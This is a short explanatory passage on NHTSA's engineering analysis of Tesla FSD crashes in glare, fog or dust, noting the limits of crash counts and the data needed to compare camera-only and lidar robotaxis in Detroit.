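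The July demand was part of the engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*. An engineering analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found the system defective. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are also not enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove with FSD on in poor visibility. In each crash, a human driver was also supposed to be watching the road through the same glare, fog or dust.

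Both companies are now bringing robotaxis to Detroit, where cars with only cameras and cars that also have lidar and radar will drive the same snowy streets. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to publish mileage and crashes for each type of weather, how often a human took over, and which days the cars did not run.
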